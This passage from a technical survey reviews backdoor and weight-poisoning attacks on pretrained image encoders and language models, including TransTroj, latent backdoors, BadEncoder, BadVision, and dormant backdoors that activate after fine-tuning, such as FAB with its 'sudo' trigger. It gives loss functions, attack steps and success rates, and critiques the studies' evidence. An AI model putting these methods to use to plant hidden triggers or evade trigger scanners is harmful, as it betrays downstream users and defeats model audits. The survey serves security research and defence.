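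The differences are larger with more labels. The table shows the share of labels for which at least one trigger had an ASR of 90% or more. The "chance" column again assumes that each trigger maps to a random label.

| Task | Labels | Triggers | Chance | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 | UOR | UOR with word search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 6 | 82% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
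| Film reviews (SST-5) | 5 | 6 | 74% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Yelp reviews | 5 | 6 | 74% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Yahoo question topics | 10 | 15 | 79% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 15 | 67% | 0% | 21% | 21% | 50% | 64% |

On the two largest tasks, UOR with the word search does about as well as chance, while the hand-picked vectors do far worse. Matching chance is an achievement, because the chance figures assume that every trigger works perfectly. But it also suggests that the learned vectors mostly avoid the crowding of the hand-picked ones and do not follow the layout of the user's labels, which the attacker has never seen. An attacker who wants one particular DBpedia category still has about a one-in-three chance of having no reliable trigger for it.

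The advantage varies with the model. The average ASR per label over eleven tasks, counting a label without a trigger as zero, was 84% on BERT, compared with 48% for POR-2. The averages were 87% and 72% on BART, and 71% and 51% on XLNet. With XLNet on DBpedia, however, the word search reduced coverage from 43% to 14%. Du and colleagues also report weak results when the attacker aimed for a particular answer to a multiple-choice question, with an ASR of 34%, compared with 7% on a clean model.

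### TransTroj: imitating an existing class

UOR spreads out its triggers without using the locations of any classes. TransTroj, Wang and colleagues' attack on image encoders, starts from a class the attacker wants, such as "dog". In a plot of a ResNet-18's output representations, dog photographs from the internet were in the same region as the dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. NeuBA's hand-picked vectors were outside that region. The attacker can therefore estimate where a class will be from a few public photographs.

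Wang and colleagues also expect this to make the backdoor last. A patch in the corner of an image never appears in the user's data, so fine-tuning does nothing to maintain its link to a label. But if triggered images produce the same vectors as images of dogs, every dog image in the user's data trains the classifier to label such vectors "dog". Rare-word triggers last because the words don't appear in the user's data, which leaves their embedding rows largely unchanged, but an image trigger has no such row.

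Wang and colleagues split the goal into two conditions. Let $F$ be the clean encoder, $\tilde F$ the backdoored one, $x\oplus t$ an image with trigger $t$, $x_t$ a normal image of the target class and $d$ a similarity measure such as the cosine. "Pre-indistinguishability" requires

$$d\big(F(x\oplus t),F(x_t)\big)>\epsilon_1,$$

so triggered images already resemble the target class before the attacker changes any weights. "Post-indistinguishability" requires the same of the released encoder:

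$$d\big(\tilde F(x\oplus t),\tilde F(x_t)\big)>\epsilon_2.$$

The attack has one stage for each condition. The attacker first averages the output vectors of ten reference images into a single vector $r$. Then the attacker freezes the clean encoder and searches for a pattern that, when added across the whole of each image, brings the vectors of 50,000 unlabelled images as close as possible to $r$. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 10 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

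In the second stage, the attacker fixes the trigger and trains the encoder to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_s|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D_s}\Big[d\big(\tilde F(x\oplus t),r\big)+\lambda\, d\big(\tilde F(x),F(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal D_s$ is the set of unlabelled images and $\lambda$ is 10. The second term keeps the vectors of clean images as they were. (The paper prints this as a quantity to minimise, which would push triggered images away from the class, so a minus sign is presumably missing.)

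Averaging the reference images matters. When the attacker used a single dog photograph, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell as low as 6% because the fine-tuned model did not recognise that photograph as a dog.

### TransTroj after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on six tasks for 20 passes through the data. They compared TransTroj with NeuBA and BadEncoder, a 2022 attack that ties a patch to the vectors of reference images. The table gives the ASR in per cent for ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

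| Task | ResNet-18: BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj | ViT-B/16: BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.8 | 13.7 | 100 | 0.1 | 82.0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 100 | 0.4 | 78.2 | 100 |
| German road signs | 5.8 | 7.7 | 100 | 0.3 | 67.9 | 100 |
| Caltech 101 objects | 1.0 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.1 | 64.9 | 99.4 |
| Caltech 256 objects | 26.9 | 2.9 | 98.8 | 0.1 | 56.3 | 99.8 |
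| Cat and dog breeds | 81.3 | 4.5 | 99.7 | 0.1 | 65.0 | 100 |

On VGG-11, an older convolutional network, TransTroj's ASR ranged from 91% to 100%. With CLIP's image encoder, it was at least 99% on three tasks after fine-tuning. Clean accuracy usually stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's, but with ViT-B/16 on cat and dog breeds it fell from 92.8% to 89.3%. Wang and colleagues also planted five triggers for five classes in one ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it separately for five tasks. The ASR was at least 98% on each.

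The comparison with NeuBA is unequal because NeuBA evidently started from weaker weights. The clean ResNet-18 listed beside NeuBA scored 60.4% on cat and dog breeds, while the one listed beside the other two attacks scored 88.1%. Wang and colleagues did not test POR or UOR.

### How much of the effect is in the weights

The first stage of TransTroj alone resembles an adversarial example attack, which needs no access to the checkpoint and makes small changes to an input so that an unaltered model gives a wrong answer. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) presents a method for building such inputs against pretrained encoders so that the later model gives a chosen answer, without using the later task's labels. If TransTroj's trigger also works on a clean encoder, some of its measured ASR does not come from weight poisoning.

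Wang and colleagues' results suggest this. They kept the second stage but replaced the optimised trigger with others, using "sunflower" as the target class. A patch had an attack success rate of 69% on CIFAR-100, 11% on Caltech 101 and 6% on Caltech 256. Random noise reached at most 20%, while faint stripes reached 91% on Caltech 101 but 1% on CIFAR-100. The optimised trigger reached 99% to 100% on all three datasets, so training the weights to respond to an arbitrary trigger was not enough.

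Their comparisons leave out the most informative control, fine-tuning a clean encoder and testing the optimised trigger on it. Without it, the high ASR shows that the trigger and weights work together, but not how much the poisoned weights add. If the trigger produces much of the ASR by itself, restoring clean weights would not make the system safe. The attack is also less convenient, because a pattern that covers the whole picture requires editing the image file, whereas the BadNets attacker only had to put a sticker on a road sign.

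### BadCLIP++: picture vectors and caption vectors

*BadCLIP++*, the 2026 attack that moves triggered images towards the centre of a target class in CLIP, uses a smaller trigger, a pattern like a QR code that covers about 0.5% of the image. The attacker inserts it into 1,500 of 500,000 training images and adds a phrase for the target class, "banana", to their captions.

CLIP can classify pictures without further training by comparing a picture's vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a banana". In this kind of test on ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes, plain BadNets poisoning had an ASR of 97.0% and BadCLIP++ had 99.99%. Training a new classifier on the frozen encoder's picture vectors reduced the ASR to 0.2% for BadNets, but only to 87.4% for BadCLIP++. The new classifier learns only from pictures, and BadNets apparently moves triggered pictures towards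 the caption for "banana" without placing them among real pictures of bananas.

Retraining the whole model on clean data left BadCLIP++ with an ASR of 99.99%, compared with 64.5% for BadNets and 53.2% for BadEncoder. Clean accuracy was about 54% for all three and 55% for a clean model after the same retraining. These accuracies are close to CLIP's caption-based scores on ImageNet, so the test probably used captions again. If so, it is weak evidence of what happens when a user fine-tunes the encoder with a new classifier, a setting in which the frozen-encoder results already show a loss.

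### When the user's task lacks the chosen class

Wang and colleagues call TransTroj fully task-agnostic and NeuBA only partly so, although a TransTroj attacker has to guess one of the user's labels. Guessing is easy for "dog" or "leopard" but much harder for a factory's private list of defects, which has no reference images on the internet. A UOR attacker doesn't have to guess a label, but must find out afterwards which labels the triggers produce.

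*BadCLIP++* tests a frozen encoder on recognizing digits in photographs of house numbers, a task with no "banana" label. The model misclassified 85% of triggered pictures, and 77% of them received the same digit. It also misclassified about 41% of clean pictures. The attacker could not choose which digit the triggered pictures received. When the attacker guesses the later task's classes wrong, a backdoor aimed at a class behaves like a single NeuBA trigger, giving most triggered inputs one arbitrary label.

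## Backdoors in vision models passed on by transfer learning

TransTroj targets a class that the user's task will probably contain. This idea goes back to 2019, when people who reused an image model usually trained only its last few layers, a practice called transfer learning. The user copies every layer except the last from the downloaded model (the teacher) into their own model (the student), adds a new last layer for their own classes, freezes the first $K$ layers and trains the rest. Users freeze the early layers because these detect edges, textures and shapes that are useful for most tasks, and a user with few labelled images could not retrain them well. Tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time recommended training only the last layer.

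Gu and colleagues had already relied on frozen layers in their Swedish road-sign experiment, but their attacker could not choose which errors the trigger caused. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker that choice with an attack they call the latent backdoor.

### The latent backdoor step by step

Suppose an attacker wants a company's future face-recognition system to mistake anyone with a certain mark for one particular employee. The teacher model recognises only celebrities, so it has no label for the employee that the attacker could poison. The latent backdoor instead ties the trigger, here the mark, to the employee's features inside the network. The attack has five steps.

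1. Add the missing class. The attacker replaces the teacher's last layer and retrains the model on photographs of the employee and of other people. If the student's task will be very different from the teacher's, such as recognising irises, the attacker uses iris images here.
2. Design the trigger. The attacker picks a layer $k$ and searches for the colours of a small square, $t$, that make marked images look like the employee at that layer:
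$$t^*=\arg\min_t\ \sum_{x}\sum_{z} D\big(F^{k}(x\oplus t),\,F^{k}(z)\big).$$
Here $F^k$ is the output of layer $k$, $x$ runs over all the attacker's images, $z$ runs over those of the employee, and $D$ is the mean squared difference.
3. Train the weights. The attacker fixes the trigger and minimises
$$\ell\big(y,F(x)\big)+\lambda\,D\big(F^{k}(x\oplus t^*),\,\phi\big),$$
where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\phi$ is the average of the employee's outputs at layer $k$.
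4. Remove the class. The attacker puts the teacher's original last layer back, so the model lists only celebrities again.
5. Release the model, with a note recommending that users freeze at least the first $k$ layers.

### Why the student completes the backdoor

The released teacher has no label for the employee, so testing its labels cannot reveal the backdoor. The company completes the backdoor when it trains its student on photographs of its staff, because the upper layers learn to output the employee's name whenever layer $k$ produces the employee's features. A photograph of a stranger with the mark produces nearly the same features at layer $k$, so the student gives it the same name.

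Here the user's data determine the label attached to a trigger, whereas with NeuBA it depends largely on the classifier's random initialization. Yao and colleagues state as a lemma that if the user freezes the first $k$ layers, the attack should succeed about as often as the student classifies clean images correctly. The argument requires the two sets of features to be very close, because the layers above can magnify a small difference. It doesn't guarantee that the attack will work if the user changes the first $k$ layers.

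### Results on four tasks

The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner covering 4% of the image. The user froze every layer up to the one the attacker chose, either the last convolutional layer or one of the fully connected layers after it. The attacker had 45 or 50 images of the target class in the first three tasks and 3 images in the last. The table gives percentages.

| Student's task | Teacher's task | ASR | ASR with one target image | Student's clean accuracy | Same, from a clean teacher |
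|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9 | Digits 0 to 4 | 96.6 | 46.6 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| U.S. road signs | German road signs | 100 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Faces of 65 people | Faces of other people | 100 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Irises of 520 people | Faces | 100 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

Yao and colleagues describe the student models' accuracy as comparable to that of clean ones, but this is generous for faces, where the error rate rose from 2.6% to 8.2%. A user who also tried a clean teacher would probably prefer it.

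When the attacker used random patterns instead of an optimised trigger on the road-sign task, the ASR stayed below 20%. The ASR also fell sharply when the attacker targeted earlier layers. Yao and colleagues attributed this to the size of those layers' outputs, about 25,000 numbers in the face model, which the optimisation could not match with the data and computing power they had.

They also tried target images from outside the user's dataset. The attack success rate was 100% with 16 smartphone photographs of American stop signs. For iris recognition, they cropped the target's eyes out of five headshots found online, trained the student on phone photographs of eight volunteers, and got a success rate of 90.8%.

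The third test was a speculative attack. The attacker doesn't know who the next president will be, but can plant a backdoor for each likely candidate and wait for someone to add the winner to a face-recognition system. The attack success rate was close to 100% with up to three targets in one teacher model and 60% with nine.

### Unfreezing more layers

Yao and colleagues tested four defences on the face task, where the attacker had tied the trigger to layer 14 of 16. Three of them either failed or had unacceptable drawbacks.

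- Neural Cleanse searches a classifier for a small pattern that sends every image to one label. It could not examine the teacher, which lacked the target label, and on the student it found a pattern unlike the real trigger.
- Fine-Pruning removes neurons that respond least to clean images and then retrains the model. The ASR began to fall only after the removal of a quarter of the neurons, and by the end accuracy was below 11.5%.
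- Blurring each image brought the ASR under 20% only when accuracy had dropped below 65%.

Training more layers was the defence that worked. The ASR fell to 0% once the student's training reached below the attacker's layer. A plausible reason is that the match between marked photographs of strangers and the employee depends on exact weights in the lower layers. As those weights change, training on the user's clean images keeps the employee's own photographs recognisable but does nothing to preserve that match.

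Training more layers also lowered accuracy on clean images, because the student had too little data for a large model. Yao and colleagues therefore suggest that users find the earliest layer an attacker could realistically use, if necessary by running the attack themselves on the downloaded model, and train that layer and all later ones.

### BadEncoder: no labels and one reference image

The latent backdoor requires labelled images of the target class and of other classes. Encoders trained on unlabelled images, or on captioned images as CLIP is, have no predefined classes. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) attacks such an encoder directly through its output representation.

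The attacker needs a clean encoder $F$, at least one reference image $x_r$ of the intended class, and a set of unlabelled images $\mathcal D_s$, called shadow data. In the main experiments, the trigger $t$ is a white square in the corner of the image. The attacker copies the encoder and trains the copy $\tilde F$ to minimise the sum of three losses, where $d$ is cosine similarity:

$$L_0=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_s|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D_s} d\big(\tilde F(x\oplus t),\tilde F(x_r)\big),$$
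$$L_1=-d\big(\tilde F(x_r),F(x_r)\big),\qquad L_2=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_s|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D_s} d\big(\tilde F(x),F(x)\big).$$

$L_0$ pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the reference image. The encoder being trained produces both embeddings, so they could drift together to a region that the user's classifier does not associate with the class. $L_1$ prevents this by keeping the reference image's embedding where the clean encoder put it, and $L_2$ does the same for ordinary images.

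With "truck" as the target class, the full attack had an ASR of 99.7%. Removing $L_1$ alone lowered it to 59.2%, and removing $L_0$ alone lowered it to 9.5%, about the share of trucks in the ten-class test set. Removing $L_2$ alone lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 50% and the ASR to 9.1%, because the damaged model no longer recognised the reference truck.

The reference image is a weak point of this attack, as with TransTroj. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks one at a time and got attack success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The user's classifier recognised only the first as a truck. Using all three together gave a success rate of 99.2%.

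The attacker's choice of shadow data matters less. When the attacker used photographs of food to poison an encoder trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, the attack success rate was 98% on a dataset of similar animals and vehicles, 93% on road signs and 85% on house numbers.

### BadEncoder with a frozen encoder

In all of these tests, the user leaves the downloaded encoder unchanged and trains a small classifier on its output vectors. Across six pairings of pretraining data and later task, the ASR was between 95.0% and 99.7%. It was at least 98.9% with an encoder that Google trained on ImageNet and at least 99.3% with CLIP. Clean accuracy rarely changed by more than a percentage point, except on house numbers. There the backdoored encoders did about ten points better than the clean ones, so a user comparing encoders on that task would pick a backdoored one. Jia and colleagues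 suspect the attacker's extra training improved the features for that noisy dataset.

Some of the attack success rate on house numbers does not come from the backdoor. A clean encoder gave the target digit for 38% of triggered images in one test and 46% in another, because that digit is the most common in the data. On the other tasks, a clean encoder gave the target class for between 2% and 12% of triggered images.

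BadEncoder depends on the encoder staying frozen. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, little of the attack's effect remained in most tests.

### From classifying a picture to finding objects in it

Freezing the encoder does not guarantee that the attack will work if the user's task is of a different kind. Object detection models draw a box around each object and name it, and instance segmentation models also mark the object's pixels. Both usually start from a pretrained image model, called the backbone, with new parts on top. In these tasks, the attacker wants the trigger to produce a false box, such as one labelled "banana" around a patch on a wall.

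Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, found that ordinary backdoors carry over poorly from image classification to object detection. They poisoned ImageNet classifiers with seven existing methods, then trained detectors on the frozen backbones. BadNets, with 10% of images poisoned, had an attack success rate of 99.99% for classification and 0.03% for detection. The best of the seven methods reached 9.4% for detection.

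They give two reasons why a backdoor learned by a classifier may not work in a detector. First, the classifier may recognise the patch by features that a detector ignores. Second, when every poisoned example is a patch pasted onto a photograph, the model links the combination of patch and background to the target label "banana". That is enough for a classifier, which judges the whole picture, but a detector has to label the region that contains the patch.

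For BadEncoder there is probably another cause. A convolutional encoder like ResNet computes its output vector by averaging a grid of features over all positions in the image. The BadEncoder losses constrain only that average, but a detector uses the grid itself. The average can match that of a banana photograph even if no single part of the grid resembles the features of a banana.

### What Pre-trained Trojan changes

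Liu and colleagues change the trigger and the images that carry it. The trigger starts as an arbitrary picture, such as a cartoon character, and a small network repaints it in the texture of the target class. To measure texture, they take a layer with $C$ feature channels on a grid of $H\times W$ positions and compute

$$G_{c,c'}=\frac{1}{CHW}\sum_{h,w}F^{h,w,c}\,F^{h,w,c'}.$$

If one channel responds to yellow and another to smooth surfaces, their entry is large when both respond at the same positions, wherever those positions are in the picture. The repainting network learns to match these entries to those of 40 photographs of bananas while keeping the outline of the original picture. Detectors and classifiers both use low-level features such as texture, so a detector is less likely to ignore this trigger.

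The attacker then places the trigger at random sizes and positions on blank white images, which give the model no background to rely on, and labels them "banana". In the main experiments, 1,300 such images, or 0.1% of the training set, were enough.

On ImageNet detection with a ResNet-50, the attack success rate (ASR) was 88.2%. It was 20.4% when the attacker pasted the same repainted trigger onto ordinary photographs, and about 70% on black or grey backgrounds. BadNets had an ASR of 0.01% at the same poisoning rate, so texture alone seems to account for about 20 points, and removing the photographs for most of the rest. On COCO, a standard detection dataset, the ASR was 87% to 99% for four target classes, and 89% to 99.6% for segmentation.

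These backbones were trained on labelled images, so the attacker could attach a label to the trigger. For the comparison with BadEncoder, Liu and colleagues attacked Google's encoder, which was trained on ImageNet without labels. They kept BadEncoder's $L_0$ and $L_2$ but left out $L_1$, so the main differences are the trigger and the white background. The table gives scores as percentages, and the detection score is mean average precision, which measures how accurately a model locates and names objects.

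| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | ASR, ImageNet classification | COCO detection score | ASR, COCO detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.8 | not given | 46.6 | not given |
| BadEncoder | 63.0 | 73.7 | 48.8 | 0.4 |
| Pre-trained Trojan | 65.8 | 98.4 | 51.2 | 37.6 |

BadEncoder may not have been optimally tuned here, since its 73.7% on classification is well below what Jia and colleagues reported on smaller tasks. But even a perfectly tuned version would have to improve greatly on the 0.4% it scored on the other task. The newer attack is also less than half as effective on that task as on classification.

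The missing clean figures matter because a clean model might also classify a patch with a banana's texture as a banana. Liu and colleagues report clean figures for a larger model, the transformer ViTAEv2-B. Its clean version has a classification ASR of 100%, which is either a misprint or a sign that the trigger fools even an unpoisoned classifier. For detection, the ASR was 0.7% for the clean model and 52.9% for the poisoned one, so the backdoor accounts for the detection result. On two systems that locate cars in three dimensions for autonomous driving, the ASR was only 10% to 12%, against zero for clean models.

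All of these detectors had frozen backbones. When Liu and colleagues unfroze one to three of ResNet-50's five stages, the ASR fell from 88% to below 20% after six epochs. They conclude that fully fine-tuning the backbone can remove the backdoor.

### Frozen encoders in vision-language models

Newer systems often use a frozen image encoder in a chatbot that answers questions about pictures. Developers connect the encoder to a language model and train the connection. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP as its encoder, and MiniGPT-4, which uses EVA, both leave the encoder unchanged, so a backdoor in it passes into the chatbot intact.

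The attack is harder against a language model, which receives a long grid of features, sometimes more than 40,000 numbers, while a simple classifier may receive 512. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack that makes the full feature grids of triggered pictures resemble that of one target picture. Much like TransTroj, it first searches for a faint pattern that already moves a clean encoder's features towards the target. It then trains the encoder to move them the rest of the way. An additional loss makes the encoder respond normally to other faint patterns, which helps it evade a search for triggers.

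The table gives the ASR in per cent, as a range over five sets of pictures. An attack counts as successful if the chatbot's caption contains the target's main subject, such as a cat lying on a carpet.

| Attack | CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 | EVA in MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern only, clean encoder | 10–53 | 0–3 |
| BadEncoder | 0–4 | 99–100 |
| BadVision | 100 | 98–99 |

The TransTroj experiments lack a control like the first row. A faint pattern alone sometimes fools the chatbot built on CLIP, but most of BadVision's effect comes from the poisoned weights. The poisoned encoder also worked in a larger version of LLaVA without further training by the attacker.

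BadEncoder's failure on CLIP seems to contradict the 99% that Jia and colleagues reported. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP has too little capacity to learn the backdoor and keep its normal abilities. In their test, BadEncoder badly damaged CLIP. Its features for clean images had a cosine similarity of only about 0.55 to the originals, and LLaVA did poorly even without a trigger. Jia and colleagues had lowered the learning rate for CLIP to a thousandth of their usual one, so different settings may explain part of the gap. Jia and colleagues also only had to fool classifiers with 10 to 43 classes.

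### Current encoders when the user trains every weight

Backdoors in current encoders are also strongest in the released version. In *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), attacks on image-only encoders had an average attack success rate of 99% on ImageNet before any defence.

Jin and colleagues tested the latent backdoor on ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2 after fine-tuning all of their weights. They measured the flip rate, the share of images outside the target class that the model assigned to the target class only when the trigger was present. On aerial photographs, the flip rate was 0.1% for ResNet-50, 0.6% for CLIP and 0.9% for DINOv2. On tissue samples from a hospital outside the training data, it was 1.9% for ResNet-50 and 2.5% for DINOv2. Including tissue images that the model assigned to the target class even without the trigger would raise the ResNet-50 figure to 57%.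 The 2019 finding that unfreezing the lower layers removes this backdoor therefore holds for newer encoders.

Jin and colleagues built an attack for full fine-tuning, using a backdoor that has almost no effect before fine-tuning. Its flip rates on the aerial photographs were 87% for ResNet-50, 49% for CLIP and 40% for DINOv2. TransTroj also survived full fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues tested it on other tasks, so the two attacks can't be compared directly. There is even less evidence for tasks other than classification. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), image classification remains the most studied target. In most of the tests of detectors and chatbots described here, the encoder stays frozen.

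## Backdoors that become active only when the model is fine-tuned

Most of the backdoors described so far already work in the released checkpoint, and the user's training then weakens them or leaves them intact. With a dormant backdoor, the released checkpoint behaves normally even when the input contains the trigger, and clean fine-tuning activates the backdoor. A user who tests the download, or relies on someone else's published tests of it, finds nothing wrong. The latent backdoor of 2019 was a forerunner, since users completed it by adding the missing class to their own model. But its trigger already produced the target person's features inside the released network, a response that the newer attacks also try to hide.

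### Simulating the user's fine-tuning

To build such a checkpoint, the attacker plays the user's part. Let $S_k(\theta)$ be the weights that result from $k$ steps of ordinary training on proxy data, starting from $\theta$. Let $\mathcal{L}_A$ be low when the model shows the planted behaviour, and let $D$ measure how far the model's outputs differ from those of a clean model $\theta_0$. The attacker minimises

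$$\mathcal{L}_A\big(S_k(\theta)\big)+\lambda\,D(\theta,\theta_0).$$

The first term rewards malicious behaviour after simulated fine-tuning, and the second rewards normal behaviour in the weights the attacker releases. In each round, the attacker copies the model, trains the copy for $k$ steps, measures how strongly the copy shows the malicious behaviour, and adjusts the original accordingly. RIPPLe started from a similar two-level problem, but it approximated the user's fine-tuning with only its first step and was not designed to hide the backdoor at release.

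The adjustment requires knowing how a change in the original weights affects the copy's final weights. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and the simulated loss is $(w-2)^2/2$. Each training step moves the weight a fraction $\eta$ of the way to 2, so moving the starting weight by 1 moves the final weight by $(1-\eta)^k$ after $k$ steps. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $k = 50$, that is 0.61. Some attackers compute this factor, and others treat it as 1 to avoid the computation. With one weight, this shortcut gets only the size of the adjustment wrong, but in a real model the factor is a very large matrix, so the direction can be wrong too.

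### Language models that change without a trigger

In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) used the shortcut on language models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their attack, FAB, simulates 50 training steps on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. It also adds a loss term $\mathcal{L}_A(\theta+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, so that the behaviour appears after many different changes to the weights.

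They planted three behaviours: mentioning McDonald's in answers, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless requests with an excuse. Once fine-tuning has activated a behaviour, it appears on ordinary prompts without a trigger, so these are not backdoors in the strict sense. In the experiments, the user fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of responses with the planted behaviour, with the figure for a clean model in brackets.

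| Behaviour and model | At release | After general instructions (Alpaca) | After programming | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert, LLaMA3.2-1B | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.1 (0.1) | 11.3 (0.0) | 27.5 (0.0) | 48.3 (0.0) |
| Advert, Phi-2 | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) | 47.2 (0.0) | 65.3 (0.0) | 43.8 (0.0) |
| Harmful answers, LLaMA3.2-1B | 14.2 (13.9) | 51.5 (10.6) | 82.8 (32.6) | 93.0 (19.8) | 73.6 (8.8) |
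| Harmful answers, LLaMA3.2-3B | 3.1 (4.4) | 55.5 (11.0) | 89.9 (42.7) | 94.7 (24.2) | 92.1 (22.5) |
| Refusals, LLaMA3.2-1B | 1.8 (2.8) | 2.0 (4.0) | 0.7 (0.4) | 25.2 (3.1) | not tested |
| Refusals, Phi-2 | 4.6 (2.6) | 6.0 (5.6) | 8.7 (0.5) | 21.7 (6.3) | not tested |

The attack worked best at removing safety training, which is also the easiest of the three goals because harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training even in a clean model. Making the model refuse requests was the hardest, since most fine-tuning data teaches a model to answer.

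FAB was largely ineffective at planting adverts and refusals when the user trained on Alpaca. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between normal answers and the planted behaviour. They also simulated the user's training on medical, programming or mathematics data, and each time the attack was weakest on the dataset they had simulated, with success rates of 2.1%, 0.5% and 1.1% respectively. Knowing the user's data therefore doesn't help the attacker with FAB, although it usually does with ordinary weight poisoning.

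The researchers also built a version designed to mention McDonald's after fine-tuning only if the prompt contained the word "sudo". With "sudo" in the prompt, the model mentioned McDonald's 68% of the time after fine-tuning on programming data, 40% after mathematics and 49% after medical questions. Without it, the rate was at most 0.4%. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 0.1% even with "sudo". This version is a true dormant backdoor, and it is more worrying than the others because even testing the fine-tuned model would miss it unless the test prompts included "sudo".

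The poisoned models did somewhat worse on general benchmarks. The LLaMA3.2-3B model built to give harmful answers solved 43% of a set of programming problems, compared with 57% for the clean model. An attacker can compensate by making the checkpoint good at a task few other models do well. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Galician before planting the backdoor. The backdoored model scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, compared with 42% for the ordinary model, and mentioned McDonald's in 92% of answers after medical fine-tuning.

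### How FAB depends on the user's settings

The main experiments used settings close to the defaults of a popular training library from Hugging Face. Gloaguen and colleagues then changed one setting at a time for the advert attack on LLaMA3.2-1B, repeating each run five times. The table gives the average percentage of answers that contained the advert.

| User's setting | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
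|---|---|---|---|
| Default (2,000 steps, AdamW, learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$) | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Learning rate $10^{-4}$ | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Adafactor optimiser | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| SGD optimiser | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

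They call the attack strongly robust, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Doubling the learning rate or changing the optimiser nearly eliminated it, and LoRA, probably the most common way to fine-tune a large language model, cut it by at least four-fifths. Their better argument is that an attacker does not need the attack to work on every user. Many people keep the default settings, and a checkpoint that turns malicious for a fraction of those who download it is still dangerous.

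Longer simulations made the backdoor more effective. After medical fine-tuning, the advert appeared in 0.5% of answers with one simulated step, 0.9% with 5, 35% with 25 and 40% with 50. A single step, as in RIPPLe, would therefore have had almost no effect here. The noise term alone produced a rate of only 0.2%, but adding it to the simulation raised the rate from 12% to 40%.

### Optimising the model and the trigger together

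Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, published in the 2026 proceedings of the AAAI conference, attacked CLIP. Their backdoor does need a trigger, a faint pattern $\delta$ over the whole image that changes each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker simulates $k$ steps of training on ImageNet to get weights $\theta_k$ and then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_k;\,x+\delta,\,y_T)+1.5\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_k;\,x,\,y)+15\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x;\theta_0)\,\|\,P(x;\theta)\big).$$

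The first term makes triggered images produce the target label $y_T$ after fine-tuning, and the second keeps clean images correctly classified. The third keeps the released model's predicted probabilities on clean images close to those of the clean model. The attacker updates the weights and the trigger together, tracing their effect through the simulated steps instead of using the shortcut.

The user then trained a LoRA on 16 images per class from one of five datasets, which covered objects, flowers, food, pets and scenes. The ASR rose from below 1% at release to above 99% after fine-tuning on any of the five, although the attacker had used only ImageNet. With plain BadNets poisoning, the ASR fell from at least 91% at release to between 4% and 64% after fine-tuning. Clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the clean model's.

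Li and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning method.

| User's method | ASR after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.5% | 89.2% |
| Training only the bias terms | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| Prompt tuning | 94.1% | 90.3% |

The ASR was 95.7% at ten times the usual learning rate, 99.2% at a tenth of it, 99.1% after 50 passes through the data instead of 20, and 100% with SGD, which had defeated FAB. But these tests seem to come from an easier setting, because their default figures match those from an experiment in which the attacker and the user had different halves of the object dataset's classes. The user also had only about 800 images, 16 per class.

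The results are strong, but the paper does not fully explain them. As printed, the third term compares the two models only on clean images, so nothing in the objective trains the released model to ignore the trigger. BadNets models also behave normally on clean images, yet their triggers work without fine-tuning. Removing the third term nevertheless raised the ASR at release from 0.3% to 99.2%, so either the term has an effect that its formula does not show or the actual training also included triggered images. The paper also does not report the ASR of the same trigger pattern on a clean CLIP after fine-tuning, so, as with TransTroj, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the poisoned weights.

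The claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the task is also too strong, because the attacker still has to guess a class that the user's task will include. The target was the first class of each dataset, and Li and colleagues rely on a concept such as "dog" having similar features everywhere.

### BadBone, where a learned prompt is the switch

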